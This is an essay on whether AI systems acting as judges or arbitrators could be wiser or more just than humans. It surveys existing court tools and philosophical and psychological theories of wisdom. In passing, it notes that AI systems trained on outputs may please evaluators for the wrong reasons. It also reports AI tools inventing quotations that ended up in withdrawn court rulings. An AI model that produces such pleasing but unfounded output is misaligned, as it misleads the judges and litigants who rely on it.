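# Whether AI Can Be Wiser or More Just Than Humans

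## What a machine judge is and what is being compared

A machine judge is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that decides a dispute between people, or whose recommendation effectively settles it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such a system could be wiser or more just than a human judge. The question has some practical importance because courts and arbitration bodies already use software to estimate risks, draft decisions and issue routine orders. It also combines several separate questions, and people often answer one of them while believing they have answered another.

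Suppose a tenant signs a twelve-month lease at €1,000 a month and leaves after seven months to care for a dying parent in another city. The landlord finds a new tenant two months later but sues for the rent for all five remaining months. An AI system reads the lease, the letters and the relevant law, and proposes that the tenant pay €2,000, the rent for the two months the flat stood empty.

The claim that €2,000 is a better verdict than the local judge would have reached is about quality, and defending it requires some account of what makes a verdict right.

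The system's good record does not show that the landlord and the tenant ought to accept its figure. If the tenant knows that the landlord turned away a willing replacement in the first week, and the papers don't mention this, the tenant has good reason to reject this verdict, even though the system is usually right. And if neither side can tell that the system is reliable, its reliability gives them no reason to accept its verdict.

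Someone might also claim that the system may bind both sides, so that court officers can take the money if the tenant refuses to pay. That claim needs its own argument too. A retired judge who lives next door might have superb judgement, and both sides might be wise to take her advice, but she cannot order anyone to pay, as even a mediocre magistrate can.

One existing product comes in both an advisory and a binding form. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US organisation that administers private dispute resolution, offers a Resolution Simulator that models how a neutral arbitrator might analyse a case. The result is not binding. The same system also drafts arbitration awards, which, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, a human arbitrator issues only where both parties have opted in. The software's analysis might be equally good in either use, but the awards are binding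 because of the parties' consent and the arbitrator's authority.

### What a judge does

A trial judge has to find the facts, such as when a tenant left and whether the landlord advertised the flat. The judge then interprets the law, which can depend on the meaning of an ordinary word. In 2024 a US appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge called the answer helpful, although it did not decide the case, according to a UChicago News report on a 2026 lecture by the legal scholar Eric Posner. Where the law allows a range of outcomes, the judge also uses discretion, for instance in letting the tenant pay by instalments.

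The judge then gives reasons, and the parties may be able to appeal. The *Policy Plans for 2026* (2025) of the Judicial Yuan, which runs Taiwan's courts, make the first court the centre of fact-finding and confine the third to reviewing the law, so a factual mistake in the first court can be hard to correct on appeal. Reasons help by giving the next court something to check. A judge of the Shilin District Court in Taipei, writing on the Judicial Yuan's site, recommends announcing judgment in the courtroom with an outline of the reasons, because the parties then understand the decision better and the appeal court can compare the outline with the case file.

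Posner doubts that a language model (an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and writes arguments in ordinary language) gives reasons in the same sense. Its arguments are plausible but may have little to do with what drove its answer. He sees a similar gap in human judges, whose published opinions are an "official story" that leaves out some of their motives. For the objection to succeed, then, the gap must be wider or more dangerous in the machine.

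Much court software does no judging. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026), a comparison of Brazil, China and the United States, separates core judicial functions from court management and dealings with the public. A program that transcribes hearings or blacks out names cannot be compared with a judge, however well it performs.

### Rules and standards

How much judgement a case requires depends partly on how lawmakers wrote the law. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the outcome in advance. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves the outcome to whoever applies it. In a lease dispute, a clause that charges a tenant two months' rent for leaving early is a rule, while a law that requires the landlord to make reasonable efforts to find a new tenant is a standard.

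Rules are easy to apply and their results are easy to predict, but they can treat very different cases alike. Under the two-month clause, a tenant who left to nurse a parent owes the same sum as one who left out of boredom. A standard lets a judge treat the two differently, but nobody knows the result beforehand, and two conscientious judges may disagree about it.

Most law mixes the two. European Union law sets compensation for a cancelled flight largely by distance, which a simple program can look up. But the airline does not have to pay if extraordinary circumstances caused the cancellation and all reasonable measures would not have prevented it, and deciding what was reasonable on a snowy evening requires judgment.

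This mixture makes it harder than it looks to hand the easy cases to a machine and keep the rest for human judges. In November 2024 Geoffrey Vos, then the second most senior judge in England and Wales, described a spectrum of decisions that AI might take or contribute to. He put setting the amount of a pension or benefit and calculating damages for injury and lost earnings at the mechanical end. Mreža's *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, a Croatian article that reports the speech, objects that somebody must first decide that a case is simple, and that disputes which look routine on paper can have deep consequences for the people in them. The lease case supports this objection, because on paper it consists of a contract, some dates and a sum owed, and the judge would learn of the dying parent only if someone thought to mention it.

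### Systems in use, and what people still decide

The systems that come closest to judging differ in how much of a judge's work they do, and risk scores do the least. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or miss a court date. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, but not to let it determine the sentence. The judge still chose between prison and probation and set the length of the term. A risk score does not help decide whether the defendant committed the crime or what the statute means.

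Drafting tools do more of the judge's work. German courts received 125,000 air-passenger cases in 2023, 80 per cent more than the year before, according to a paper from the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. The paper describes FraUKe, a program that Frankfurt tested on such claims. It analyses the parties' filings, extracts basic data and suggests blocks of text for the judgment. Mreža describes a somewhat larger role, in which FraUKe produces structured drafts from earlier cases and rulings, but judges still edit and finalise the text. The judge also decides whether the airline's excuse is good enough. Hesse, the state that includes Frankfurt, has since joined a project called MAKI, which builds several language models into the electronic case file. *Neues aus dem Forum KI* (2025), from the Hessisches Ministerium der Justiz, gave the goal for that year as preparing a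 pilot on passenger claims.

Taiwan's tool was designed to do more. According to Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, a law firm's note of November 2023, the judge first enters whether the defendant is guilty and whether they confessed, which articles of law apply, and whether to take the facts from the indictment. The program then produces a complete draft, including facts, reasoning and sentence. The judge therefore decides guilt before the program writes the reasons, although a judgment presents the verdict as following from them. The judge formally decides the sentence too, but starts from the figure in the draft. Some legislators feared a "guilty judgment generator". The Judicial Yuan postponed the trial run from September to November 2023 and narrowed it to drink-driving cases in two district courts. Liu (2026), in *The Limits of Generative AI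 in the Drafting of Judicial Documents*, records that the Judicial Yuan later suspended the system.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, according to *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The parties submit their claims and evidence and correct the software's summaries of them. The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed and issues the final version. The AAA says the human always decides the outcome. But the parties never see the draft or the analysis of the issues, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed.

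Estonia's "robot judge", the best-known example of a fully automated judge, does not exist. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing one for small claims. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the article misleading and denied that there had ever been such a project. Estonia had a payment-order procedure for debts, which covered around half of all civil cases. Court officials ran it, while software tracked deadlines and generated and sent every document, with no signature needed. The ministry planned to automate the procedure further. AI Justice Atlas' *Estonia* (2026), from Oxford, describes a semi-automated procedure for claims up to €8,000 in which a computer generates and issues orders automatically, based on the information the parties supply. Both accounts may be accurate for their dates.

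Either way, the Estonian software is a poor example of machine wisdom. The procedure works for debts that the debtor does not seriously contest, so there is little to judge. Lenders also used payment orders to collect consumer loans. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges concluded the procedure does not suit consumer credit, where lenders were neglecting the principles of responsible lending. Responsible lending is a standard, and somebody has to look at the evidence to apply it.

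In all of these systems except perhaps Estonia's, a person formally makes the decision. Germany's constitution requires this, according to the federal justice ministry. Any of these systems could still be a machine judge, because a recommendation that people always accept settles a dispute as surely as an order does. The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts say in *Grundlagenpapier 2026* (2026) that if users cannot follow how a system reached its result, humans lose control and the system in effect acts autonomously. The German government also lists the human tendency to trust automated suggestions blindly among the risks, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*. An arbitrator who approves 99 drafts out of 100 may have excellent drafts or may have stopped reading them, and the approval rate alone cannot show which. Planting errors in some drafts and counting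 how many the arbitrator catches would be a better test.

### Which human

"Better than a human judge" also doesn't specify which human judge, and the choice can reverse the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that lease disputes have right answers and that an AI system reaches them in 85 cases out of 100, the average judge in 80, the best judge in the country in 95, and a rushed court in 70. The system is better than the average judge and the rushed court but worse than the best judge.

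A panel of judges can be more accurate than the system even when none of its members is. If three average judges, each right 80 times in 100, vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 times in 100 (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But judges share a training and a body of precedent, so they probably share some mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, the panel would be right only 80 times in 100, less often than the system.

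A system can also be more accurate than a judge on average but much less accurate in cases like this tenant's. Suppose 80 of the 100 disputes are routine and 20 involve something unusual, like the dying parent. A system that gets 95 per cent of the routine cases and 45 per cent of the unusual ones right scores 85 per cent overall. A judge who gets 82 per cent of the routine cases and 72 per cent of the unusual ones right scores 80 per cent.

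The right comparison depends on the question. Someone asking whether a machine could be wise at all will want to compare it with the best human judgement. For a legislator deciding whether to offer litigants an AI system, the more relevant comparison is with the court they would otherwise face, which may be very busy. According to figures an anonymous source gave the Taipei Times (2023), Taiwanese criminal judges each handled 59.67 cases a month in 2022, or nearly three every working day. The Shilin judge schedules two to five minutes for a civil case in which only one side is likely to argue. Cologne's local court alone received about 37,300 air-passenger cases in 2023. A tenant waiting in a queue like that gains little from knowing that an attentive judge with more time would have asked about the parent.

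An overloaded court is a flawed baseline, though, because the overload can be reduced in other ways. Courts can hire judges or simplify their procedures. The Shilin judge recommends sending willing parties to mediators, so that judges have time for the disputes that need it. A fair test would compare an AI system with the best alternative use of the same money, which may well be a harder standard to meet than the existing queue.

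A machine judge may be called better because it is faster and less expensive or because its decisions are more just. The AAA reports that its system resolves cases 20 to 25 per cent faster and cuts costs by 35 per cent or more. Those are real advantages over a slow and expensive process, but they are not evidence that the awards are more just than those of a good arbitrator with enough time. Posner's experiments come closer to comparing quality. He found that the models applied the law rigidly, much as law students do, and asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges.

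Fewer human judges now work without AI. Surveys that Posner cites suggest that a majority of US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, so the realistic alternative to a machine judge is often a human judge who uses AI. A judge using AI can do worse than one working alone. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants found invented quotations and misstated case outcomes in them. Researchers who compare a language model with human judges now need to record whether the judges also used one.

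## What wisdom is

A machine judge might decide lease disputes better than the local court without being wise, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without being wise. People who hope for a wise judge want more than a good record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) reports that philosophers agree on one point, that wise people do well in what they know or believe about how to live. They disagree about whether wisdom requires justified belief, knowledge or understanding, and whether a wise person also has to be good.

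### Socrates and the limits of knowledge

Plato's *Apology*, translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1* (1914), presents Socrates' defence at his trial. A friend had asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the oracle answered that nobody was. Socrates did not think he was wise, so he looked for someone wiser. The politicians he questioned thought they knew things they did not. The poets could not explain their own poems, and almost any bystander could discuss them better. The craftsmen knew their crafts, but because of this they thought they were also wise about the most important matters. Socrates concluded that he was wiser than these men in one small respect, since he did not think he knew what he did not know.

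Philosophers have drawn two definitions of wisdom from the story. The first, that people are wise to the extent that they believe they are not wise, is wrong because many foolish people know that they are foolish. For example, a man who has gambled away his house twice may correctly believe that he is not wise. A wise person probably also needs some confidence in her own judgement to advise others.

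Under the other definition, which concerns knowledge, people are wise to the extent that they do not believe they have the answers to the deepest philosophical questions. A first-year student who admits to having no idea what justice is fully meets this condition. Someone who had worked out what justice is, and knew they had, would count as less wise as a result.

Humility seems to be a trait of wise people rather than what makes them wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom*, an earlier entry by the philosopher Sharon Ryan, also rejects a definition based on accuracy instead of modesty, in which a wise person believes she knows something exactly when she does know it. Someone could know very little, all of it trivial, and be perfectly accurate about how little she knows, but nobody would go to her for advice.

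### Practical and theoretical wisdom

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes theoretical wisdom from practical wisdom. Theoretical wisdom is knowledge of the highest things, including first principles and what follows from them. Practical wisdom, or phronesis, is a true and reasoned capacity to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. He thought the early Greek philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras had only theoretical wisdom, because they knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was to their own advantage.

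Practical wisdom requires knowing particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome. People learn particulars from experience, which is why Aristotle thinks the young can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise. He adds that in subjects whose principles come from experience, the young have no conviction and "merely use the proper language".

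Rosalind Hursthouse, a contemporary philosopher in Aristotle's tradition, describes part of this grasp as perceptiveness. A perceptive person notices that someone who is smiling is hurt, or that a man who seems shifty is only embarrassed. A trial judge who mistakes embarrassment for shiftiness will disbelieve an honest witness, and general knowledge about honesty will not correct the mistake.

Aristotle also separates practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has chosen. A lawyer who finds the surest way to cheat a widow is clever but not wise. Virtue makes people aim at the right things, and wickedness distorts their view of what is worth pursuing, so Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. For the same reason, he denies that practical wisdom is a craft. A craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better than one who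 can't help it, but a person who acts badly on purpose is worse than one who does so unintentionally. He counts judging in court as a branch of political wisdom, which he regards as the same state of mind as practical wisdom, so on his account a wise judge needs a good character as well as a good intellect.

The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb thinks that even a deeply evil person could be wise. He also describes a very knowledgeable man who is so depressed that he stays in his room and no longer wants a good life. Whitcomb would call this man wise and take his advice to heart. Critics reply that there is something irrational about knowing how to live well and refusing to try, and that wisdom rules out this kind of irrationality.

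The depressed man does at least show that someone can give wise advice without living wisely. Litigants need a judge to rule wisely and have less reason to care whether the judge is wise in private life. The evil sage is more worrying, because he might know exactly what his visitors should do and tell them something else. Even if wisdom does not by definition require goodness, people who rely on an adviser have reason to want the adviser to be good.

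Philosophers also disagree about whether theoretical wisdom is wisdom at all. Whitcomb thinks that if two people know equally well how to live, and one also knows more about an academic subject, that person is wiser. The philosopher Shane Ryan denies that knowing a bit more chemistry makes anyone wiser. Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, cites a survey in which North American students and adults were asked to name wise people and intelligent people. They named Gandhi, Confucius and Socrates as wise, Einstein and Stephen Hawking as intelligent, and only Oprah Winfrey as both.

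Such a survey shows how people use the word, which may not settle what wisdom is. But Grimm also argues that we call people wise in areas where it is uncertain what matters or how to achieve it. He says this is why "wise about gardening" sounds natural and "wise about mathematics" does not. If he is right, a system's success in proving theorems is not evidence that it is wise.

### Knowing how to live

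The American philosopher Robert Nozick defined wisdom as what people need to understand to live well, cope with their central problems and avoid the dangers they face. In his account, a wise person knows, among other things, the most important goals in life and how to reach them without sacrificing too much. She also knows what different kinds of people are like, when she has achieved enough of something, which limitations she has to accept, what her real motives are, and how to cope with tragedy.

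Grimm thinks wisdom requires three kinds of knowledge. A wise person knows what is good or important for well-being, where she stands in relation to it, and a strategy for obtaining it. Experience teaches much of the first kind. For example, a man who dreads losing his job may lose it, struggle through, and discover that losing his friends or his integrity would have been much worse.

Grimm supports the second requirement with the example of a husband who rightly believes that a loving marriage is important but wrongly believes that he has one. His selfishness has been damaging the marriage for years, and because he doesn't know it, he makes no effort to change. He clearly seems to be a fool, although he knows what matters. A judge needs the corresponding knowledge about the parties. A judge who values family obligations but never learns that the tenant left to nurse a dying parent is in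 much the same position as the husband.

Grimm deliberately leaves open what is good for people. This makes his account easy to accept, but it also lets two people who accept it disagree completely about who is wise. If one thinks a good life is mainly about duty and the other mainly about enjoyment, they will choose different advisers.

A further difficulty is how specific the knowledge has to be. Knowing how to open a blocked airway in an emergency could matter enormously to someone's well-being, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that it would be odd to call a person wiser for knowing it. One could restrict wisdom to general knowledge about the good life, but then wise people would have less to offer someone facing a specific, pressing decision.

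### Why hearsay is not enough

Shane Ryan argues that wisdom requires understanding, not only knowledge. One reason for this view is that people can gain knowledge by believing what a reliable person tells them, and knowledge about life gained only in this way doesn't seem to make someone wise.

Suppose a woman keeps a notebook of her aunt's advice. The aunt is always right, and the niece has good reason to think so, so the niece knows a great deal about how to live. One piece of advice is to apologise first after a quarrel, even if she was only partly at fault. When she quarrels with her husband because he has lied about money, she can't tell whether the advice applies, because she never knew why it was good. If a friend in a similar position asks for help, the niece can read the advice aloud, but she can't explain it or adapt it to the friend's marriage. The aunt can do both, and most of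 us would say the aunt is the wise one.

Aristotle considers the objection that we could simply obey the wise, just as sick people obey doctors without learning medicine. He answers partly that practical wisdom is worth having for its own sake. He also holds that someone who does just acts for reasons other than the acts themselves is not yet a just person. This is a good answer if the aim is to become good, but a weaker one if the aim is to get good decisions made, since a person who always obeyed a wise adviser might live rather well. The niece lacks wisdom, but her life may not be much worse for it until something happens that the notebook does not cover.

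The claim is only that a wise person needs more than testimony. Wise people can still need testimony too, and Aristotle tells his readers to heed the unproved sayings of experienced people, because experience has "given them an eye". A language model, which learned about human life from what people wrote, may or may not be in the niece's position.

### Justified belief instead of knowledge

Sharon Ryan thinks a knowledge requirement is too strict. People can only know what is true, and much of what the ancients believed was false. Ptolemy, the astronomer who put the earth at the centre of the universe, had excellent reasons for a mistaken theory. If wisdom requires extensive knowledge, she argues, almost everybody who died long ago, including Socrates and Confucius, fails to count as wise through no fault of their own.

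Her Deep Rationality Theory therefore sets four conditions for wisdom, which her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives as individually necessary and together sufficient. First, a wise person has justified beliefs about a wide variety of academic subjects. Second, they have justified beliefs about how to live rationally, which covers morality and practical affairs as well as reasoning. Third, they are committed to living that way. Fourth, they have very few unjustified beliefs and are sensitive to their limitations.

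Fileva and Tresan (2012), in *Wisdom Beyond Rationality*, reply with a case in which a justified mistake seems to disqualify someone from being wise. A man reads an argument for an extreme moral theory that requires him to give up his own children so that surgeons can use their organs to save a larger number of people. The argument contains a fallacy so subtle that he could hardly have noticed it, and the moral authorities he has reason to trust all accept the conclusion. His belief is justified, but if he acts on it, nobody will call him wise. They accept that wisdom then depends partly on luck, as it already does because it depends on intelligence.

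They also think the first condition excludes too many people. Gandhi does not seem to have had well-grounded opinions on everything from art to geography, and a single parent in financial trouble may be wise to put off learning about such subjects.

Fileva and Tresan's other main case is a colonel who believes, with justification, that he has orders to do something immoral and that disobedience will ruin his family. He can meet all of Sharon Ryan's conditions for wisdom and still not know what to do. Ryan answers that a wise person will have justified beliefs about which consideration matters more, but this leaves "matters" unexplained, and that is most of what we wanted to understand. Fileva and Tresan propose that wisdom is an ability to weigh values and act on the result, and that it takes strength of character, because the colonel has to live with the consequences of whatever he decides.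 They compare it to musical ability, which nobody would describe as a set of justified beliefs about which sounds to make.

The verdicts on Ptolemy and the organ case are compatible if it matters what the mistake is about. Being wrong about planets doesn't impair a person's judgement about children. Shane Ryan's requirement that a wise person understand how to live fits both verdicts fairly well, since someone can understand a subject while being wrong about some details. A drawback is that Aristotle may not count as wise by this standard, if his defence of slavery shows that he failed to understand how people should live together.

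### The psychologists' models

Psychologists have wanted definitions they can test. Paul Baltes and Ursula Staudinger's Berlin wisdom model defines wisdom as "expertise in the fundamental pragmatics of life" (quoted in Tsai, *Wisdom*). Researchers give people a difficult life problem and ask them to think aloud. Trained raters then score the answers on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, procedural knowledge of how to handle it, awareness of how circumstances change over a lifetime, tolerance of different values, and the ability to recognise and manage uncertainty.

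Robert Sternberg's balance theory gives more weight to a wise person's goals. Sternberg defines wisdom as the use of intelligence and creativity, guided by values, for a common good. It requires balancing one's own interests, other people's and those of the wider world. A brilliant fraudster could do well on several of the Berlin criteria, but he wouldn't meet Sternberg's definition because he isn't pursuing a common good.

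Some psychologists also survey the public about what wisdom is. The philosopher John Kekes objects that no historian or jurist would settle a hard question by asking people at random. His objection is fair if researchers treat the answers as a theory of wisdom, but the answers are still useful evidence of what people look for in a wise adviser.

Recent models of wisdom have converged on a group of skills that includes sensitivity to context, intellectual humility, balancing interests and integrating different points of view. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues call these skills perspectival metacognition in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026). Metacognition is managing one's own thinking, for example by checking a sum. The perspectival kind applies when several viewpoints are partly right and nobody can simply mark them correct or incorrect.

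### How wise reasoning might work

Johnson and colleagues start with the problems that people need wisdom for, which they call intractable because analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve them. A problem may be intractable because values conflict and there is no common scale for comparing them, or because the result may change what a person wants, as having a child can. Sometimes nobody can list the possible outcomes, the situation is unlike anything in past experience, or the process behind it keeps changing. There may also be a best answer, but finding it would take an impossible amount of computation.

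One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows a patient's history better than she does. Another is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has already lost and works out what might have caused the loss.

People deal with such problems using what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which produce possible answers. Some are heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case". Others involve building a story about what caused the situation and where it may lead. Formal procedures also count, including the risk-scoring algorithms that Daphne consults. People have many strategies that conflict with one another. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are each good advice in some situations.

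A wise reasoner therefore also needs ways to manage the strategies. In the lease dispute from the previous section, the rule that people should keep their contracts suggests an award of €5,000, the rent for all five remaining months. The rule that people should recover only what they lost suggests €2,000, for the two months the flat stood empty, and splitting the difference suggests €3,500.

Before choosing, the judge needs to find out what information is missing, which Johnson and colleagues call input-seeking. Here she needs to ask why the tenant left and whether the landlord turned away a replacement. She then has to resolve the conflict by deciding which rule suits this case. Finally, she checks whether the result is plausible, which they call outcome monitoring. An award of €5,000 fails this check because the landlord would collect rent twice for the three months when a new tenant was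 also paying.

Perspectival metacognition helps with all of this. Daphne uses several of its skills together. She recognises that she doesn't understand the symptoms (intellectual humility) and asks her colleague (perspective seeking). She considers whether this patient is too unusual for his experience to apply (context adaptability), then adopts his view (epistemic deference). Johnson and colleagues also count imagining different ways a situation could develop and balancing competing interests among these skills. They believe that AI systems are particularly weak at this kind of metacognition, although that claim is about particular systems and could soon be out of date.

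On this account, wisdom requires more than good answers. Johnson and colleagues note that developers usually train a system based on its outputs, and that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A system trained this way could imitate a wise person's decisions without being wise.

Good reasoning of this kind isn't enough either. A skilled con artist knows the limits of his knowledge, sees the situation from his victim's point of view, and plans for several outcomes. Johnson and colleagues accept that metacognition is only part of wisdom and that most models of wisdom also include concern for others. They suggest that such concern may often be the most effective policy even for a selfish person, because he has to deal with the same people again and protect his reputation. That is plausible in a village or a long business relationship, but less so between a landlord and a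 former tenant who will never meet again.

### Whether psychologists are measuring wisdom

In *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020), Swartwood argues that we cannot be confident that the standard psychological tests measure practical wisdom or its components. He defines practical wisdom as the understanding that enables a person to decide reliably well what they ought to do, all things considered, in particular situations. He reasons from other high achievements, where we can be confident in a test only if its designers have tied it to a clear and representative account of success. Success in practical wisdom means getting particular decisions right, and the existing tests are not tied to an account of that.

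His main evidence for the first premise comes from chess and teaching. Researchers can tell who is good at chess by who wins, so they could discover that choosing the best move is a good test of expertise and that recalling positions is a much poorer one. In a study of more than 3,000 US teachers, researchers assigned pupils to teachers at random. A measure that combined pupils' past results, lesson observations and pupil feedback predicted how much the pupils would learn. Ratings of whether teachers followed general good practice in videotaped lessons did not predict this nearly as well, even though the practices, such as giving useful feedback, sound obviously right.

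Swartwood then imagines a game called Mess, which people play with chess pieces but without any agreed way of telling who has won. Nobody could design a test of skill at Mess, and he thinks designing a test of wisdom is a similar problem.

One of the Berlin prompts concerns a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. A highly rated answer says that this is usually a bad idea, but that she might be terminally ill, have just lost her parents, or live in another culture. Swartwood objects that a clever undergraduate could say the same after a course in anthropology. The answer lists things that could matter but doesn't show that the speaker could tell which ones matter for a particular girl.

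Swartwood makes a similar objection to tests of wise reasoning. Igor Grossmann, who co-wrote the 2026 framework, helped develop these tests. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn wonders whether to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck could consider everyone's perspective with an open mind, including the slaveholder's, and still reach the badly wrong conclusion that Jim is somebody's property and should go back. Swartwood concludes that the tests may pick out things a wise person needs, as a chess player needs to know the rules, but that these things do not distinguish wise people from everyone else.

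This is a serious problem for anyone who would call a machine wise for acknowledging uncertainty and mentioning both sides. Swartwood is less convincing when he argues that psychologists should probably give up trying to measure practical wisdom. He may be right that no set of rules could capture wise decisions in every situation. But he has no doubt that returning Jim would be wrong, and a test made up of cases that clear could at least identify people with terrible judgement. It would be much less useful for telling good judgement from excellent judgement, since the cases that separate them are likely to be ones on which thoughtful people disagree.

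Others have tried to bring the tests closer to Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, or phronesis. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues complain that many psychologists study wise thinking without the attention to context and emotion that phronesis involves. The Jubilee Centre's *New Short Phronesis Measure* introduces a psychometric scale meant to assess practical wisdom directly. By Swartwood's standard, the scale should be judged by whether high scorers go on to make better decisions in particular cases.

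### What each account requires

The table lists what each account requires for a human or machine to be wise. "No" means the account does not make the item a separate requirement.

| Account | Beliefs or knowledge | Understanding | Character | Emotion | A life lived | Is good performance enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic humility | Modest beliefs about one's own wisdom or knowledge | No | Humility | No | No | No |
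| Aristotle: theoretical wisdom | First principles and what follows from them | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Aristotle: practical wisdom | Human goods and particular facts | Yes | Moral virtue | Right desire | Experience and action | No |
| Grimm | What is good, where one stands, how to obtain it | No | No | No | Attaining the goods, for full wisdom only | No |
| Shane Ryan | Beliefs that nearly always fit the evidence | Of how to live well | Commitment to living well | No | No | No |
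| Sharon Ryan | Justified beliefs about academic subjects and how to live | No | Commitment to living rationally | Justified beliefs about which emotions are fitting | Commitment, but not success | No |
| Berlin model | Facts and procedures about life | Of context, values and uncertainty | Not measured | Not measured | No | Yes, in answers that raters score |
| Balance theory | Intelligence and creativity | No | Values that serve a common good | No | No | No, the aim matters |
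| Johnson and colleagues | A stock of strategies | Of when each strategy applies | Concern for others, in most models | No | No | No, the reasoning matters |
| Swartwood | No | Of what to do in particular cases | Left open | Left open | No | No, but good decisions are the test |

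## Whether a machine can have practical wisdom

Most definitions of wisdom would cover a machine that met their conditions. Philosophers who think no machine could be practically wise therefore argue that machines lack something wisdom requires, whether the ability to choose ends, experience of life, the right reasons for acting, or concern about what happens. These arguments overlap, but refuting one may not refute another.

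### Choosing ends

A satellite navigation system finds the quickest route to any address, including one the driver would do better to avoid. The philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai has reconstructed an argument that every machine has this limitation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is wise only if it can deliberate about the final goal of the domain it works in.
2. An intelligent agent, as AI researchers use the term, can't do this. It only finds means to a goal.
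3. An artificially wise system would at its core be an intelligent agent.
4. So no artificial system can be wise.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Critics object similarly to the view that wisdom is a skill, since a chess player has to know how to win but doesn't have to ask whether winning is worthwhile. Tsai replies that experts can and should deliberate about the goal of their field.

A doctor's end, for example, is health, but that gives her very little guidance on how to treat a ninety-year-old man with advanced cancer. She has to decide whether health, for him, means a few more months of life or fewer days in hospital. Philosophers call this specification, which means making a vague end definite enough to act on. A machine that has to recommend a fair settlement of the lease dispute faces the same kind of task, because it has to work out whether fairness here means holding the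 tenant to the contract or compensating the landlord for what he lost. If it does this well, it has deliberated about its end, even though somebody else supplied the words "fair settlement".

Aristotle might not accept the first premise either. He says that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, and that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. On his view, good character supplies the right ends. People get many of their ends from their parents, so a machine would be no worse off merely because its ends came from its designers, though it would matter a great deal whether those ends were good.

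Practical wisdom involves more than specification, because a person can also conclude that a whole activity is wrong. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) describes how for-profit colleges in the United States used algorithms to find students for expensive courses that did not improve their job prospects. The algorithms looked for people in the poorest postal codes who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans, or whose searches suggested post-traumatic stress. Unlike a human recruiter, the algorithms could not have asked whether this was right and resigned.

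That is a fair description of advertising software, but a current language model can write a competent criticism of such a scheme and may refuse to help with it. A sceptic who says that the refusal only reflects the model's training needs to explain why that counts against the model, when the recruiter's conscience was also shaped by the recruiter's past.

### Experience of life

Another argument starts from the thought that nobody learns what grief is from a definition.

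1. Practical wisdom requires understanding what harm and benefit mean to people.
2. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand this.
3. Machines have felt neither.
4. So machines cannot be practically wise.

Véliz defends the second premise. She thinks that sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, works as a kind of internal laboratory. When we consider doing something that would injure a person, we imagine the result, remember what pain is like, and flinch, which helps deter us. She thinks we need to have felt something ourselves, but not necessarily the same experience as the other person. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can still feel for a woman in labour.

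In *Artificial Wisdom?*, the legal scholar Joshua Davis (2019) applies a similar argument to courts. He accepts that AI may become far better than people at describing, predicting and persuading, including in legal practice. But he suggests that people may still have a permanent role, because law requires moral judgement and moral judgement may require a first-person perspective, the experience of being the one who has to decide.

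In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) disputes the second premise. She distinguishes knowing what pain feels like from knowing about pain as an observer. An observer can know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes the way people act. She thinks this is enough to know what one ought to do. For example, we know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, and why, although we have no idea what suffering is like for an octopus. Our own experience can also mislead us, as when a woman who has sometimes been sad wrongly assumes that she understands depression.

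However, the people in these examples have all felt something, and Véliz can say that they extrapolate from those feelings. Semler admits that nobody knows of a being that has moral understanding but no consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. But she thinks her opponents have to explain what feeling adds that information could not.

One possible answer is a sense of proportion. A man who has nursed a dying parent knows how a month of broken sleep can make a competent adult ignore three letters from a landlord, so he won't take the silence for bad faith. But carers have often described such things, and a language model has read many of their descriptions. If it gives the unanswered letters the same weight as he does, in this case and in unfamiliar ones, his experience has not given him better judgement than the model has. If it treats the silence as bad faith, its reading hasn't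 been enough. The second premise can therefore be partly tested, at least as a claim about judgement and not about feeling.

The niece with the notebook also had plenty of information, but she lacked understanding, which is different from lacking feeling. Semler borrows a list of abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills associates with moral understanding. They include following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. A machine with these abilities would have the understanding the niece lacked, and none of them obviously requires feeling.

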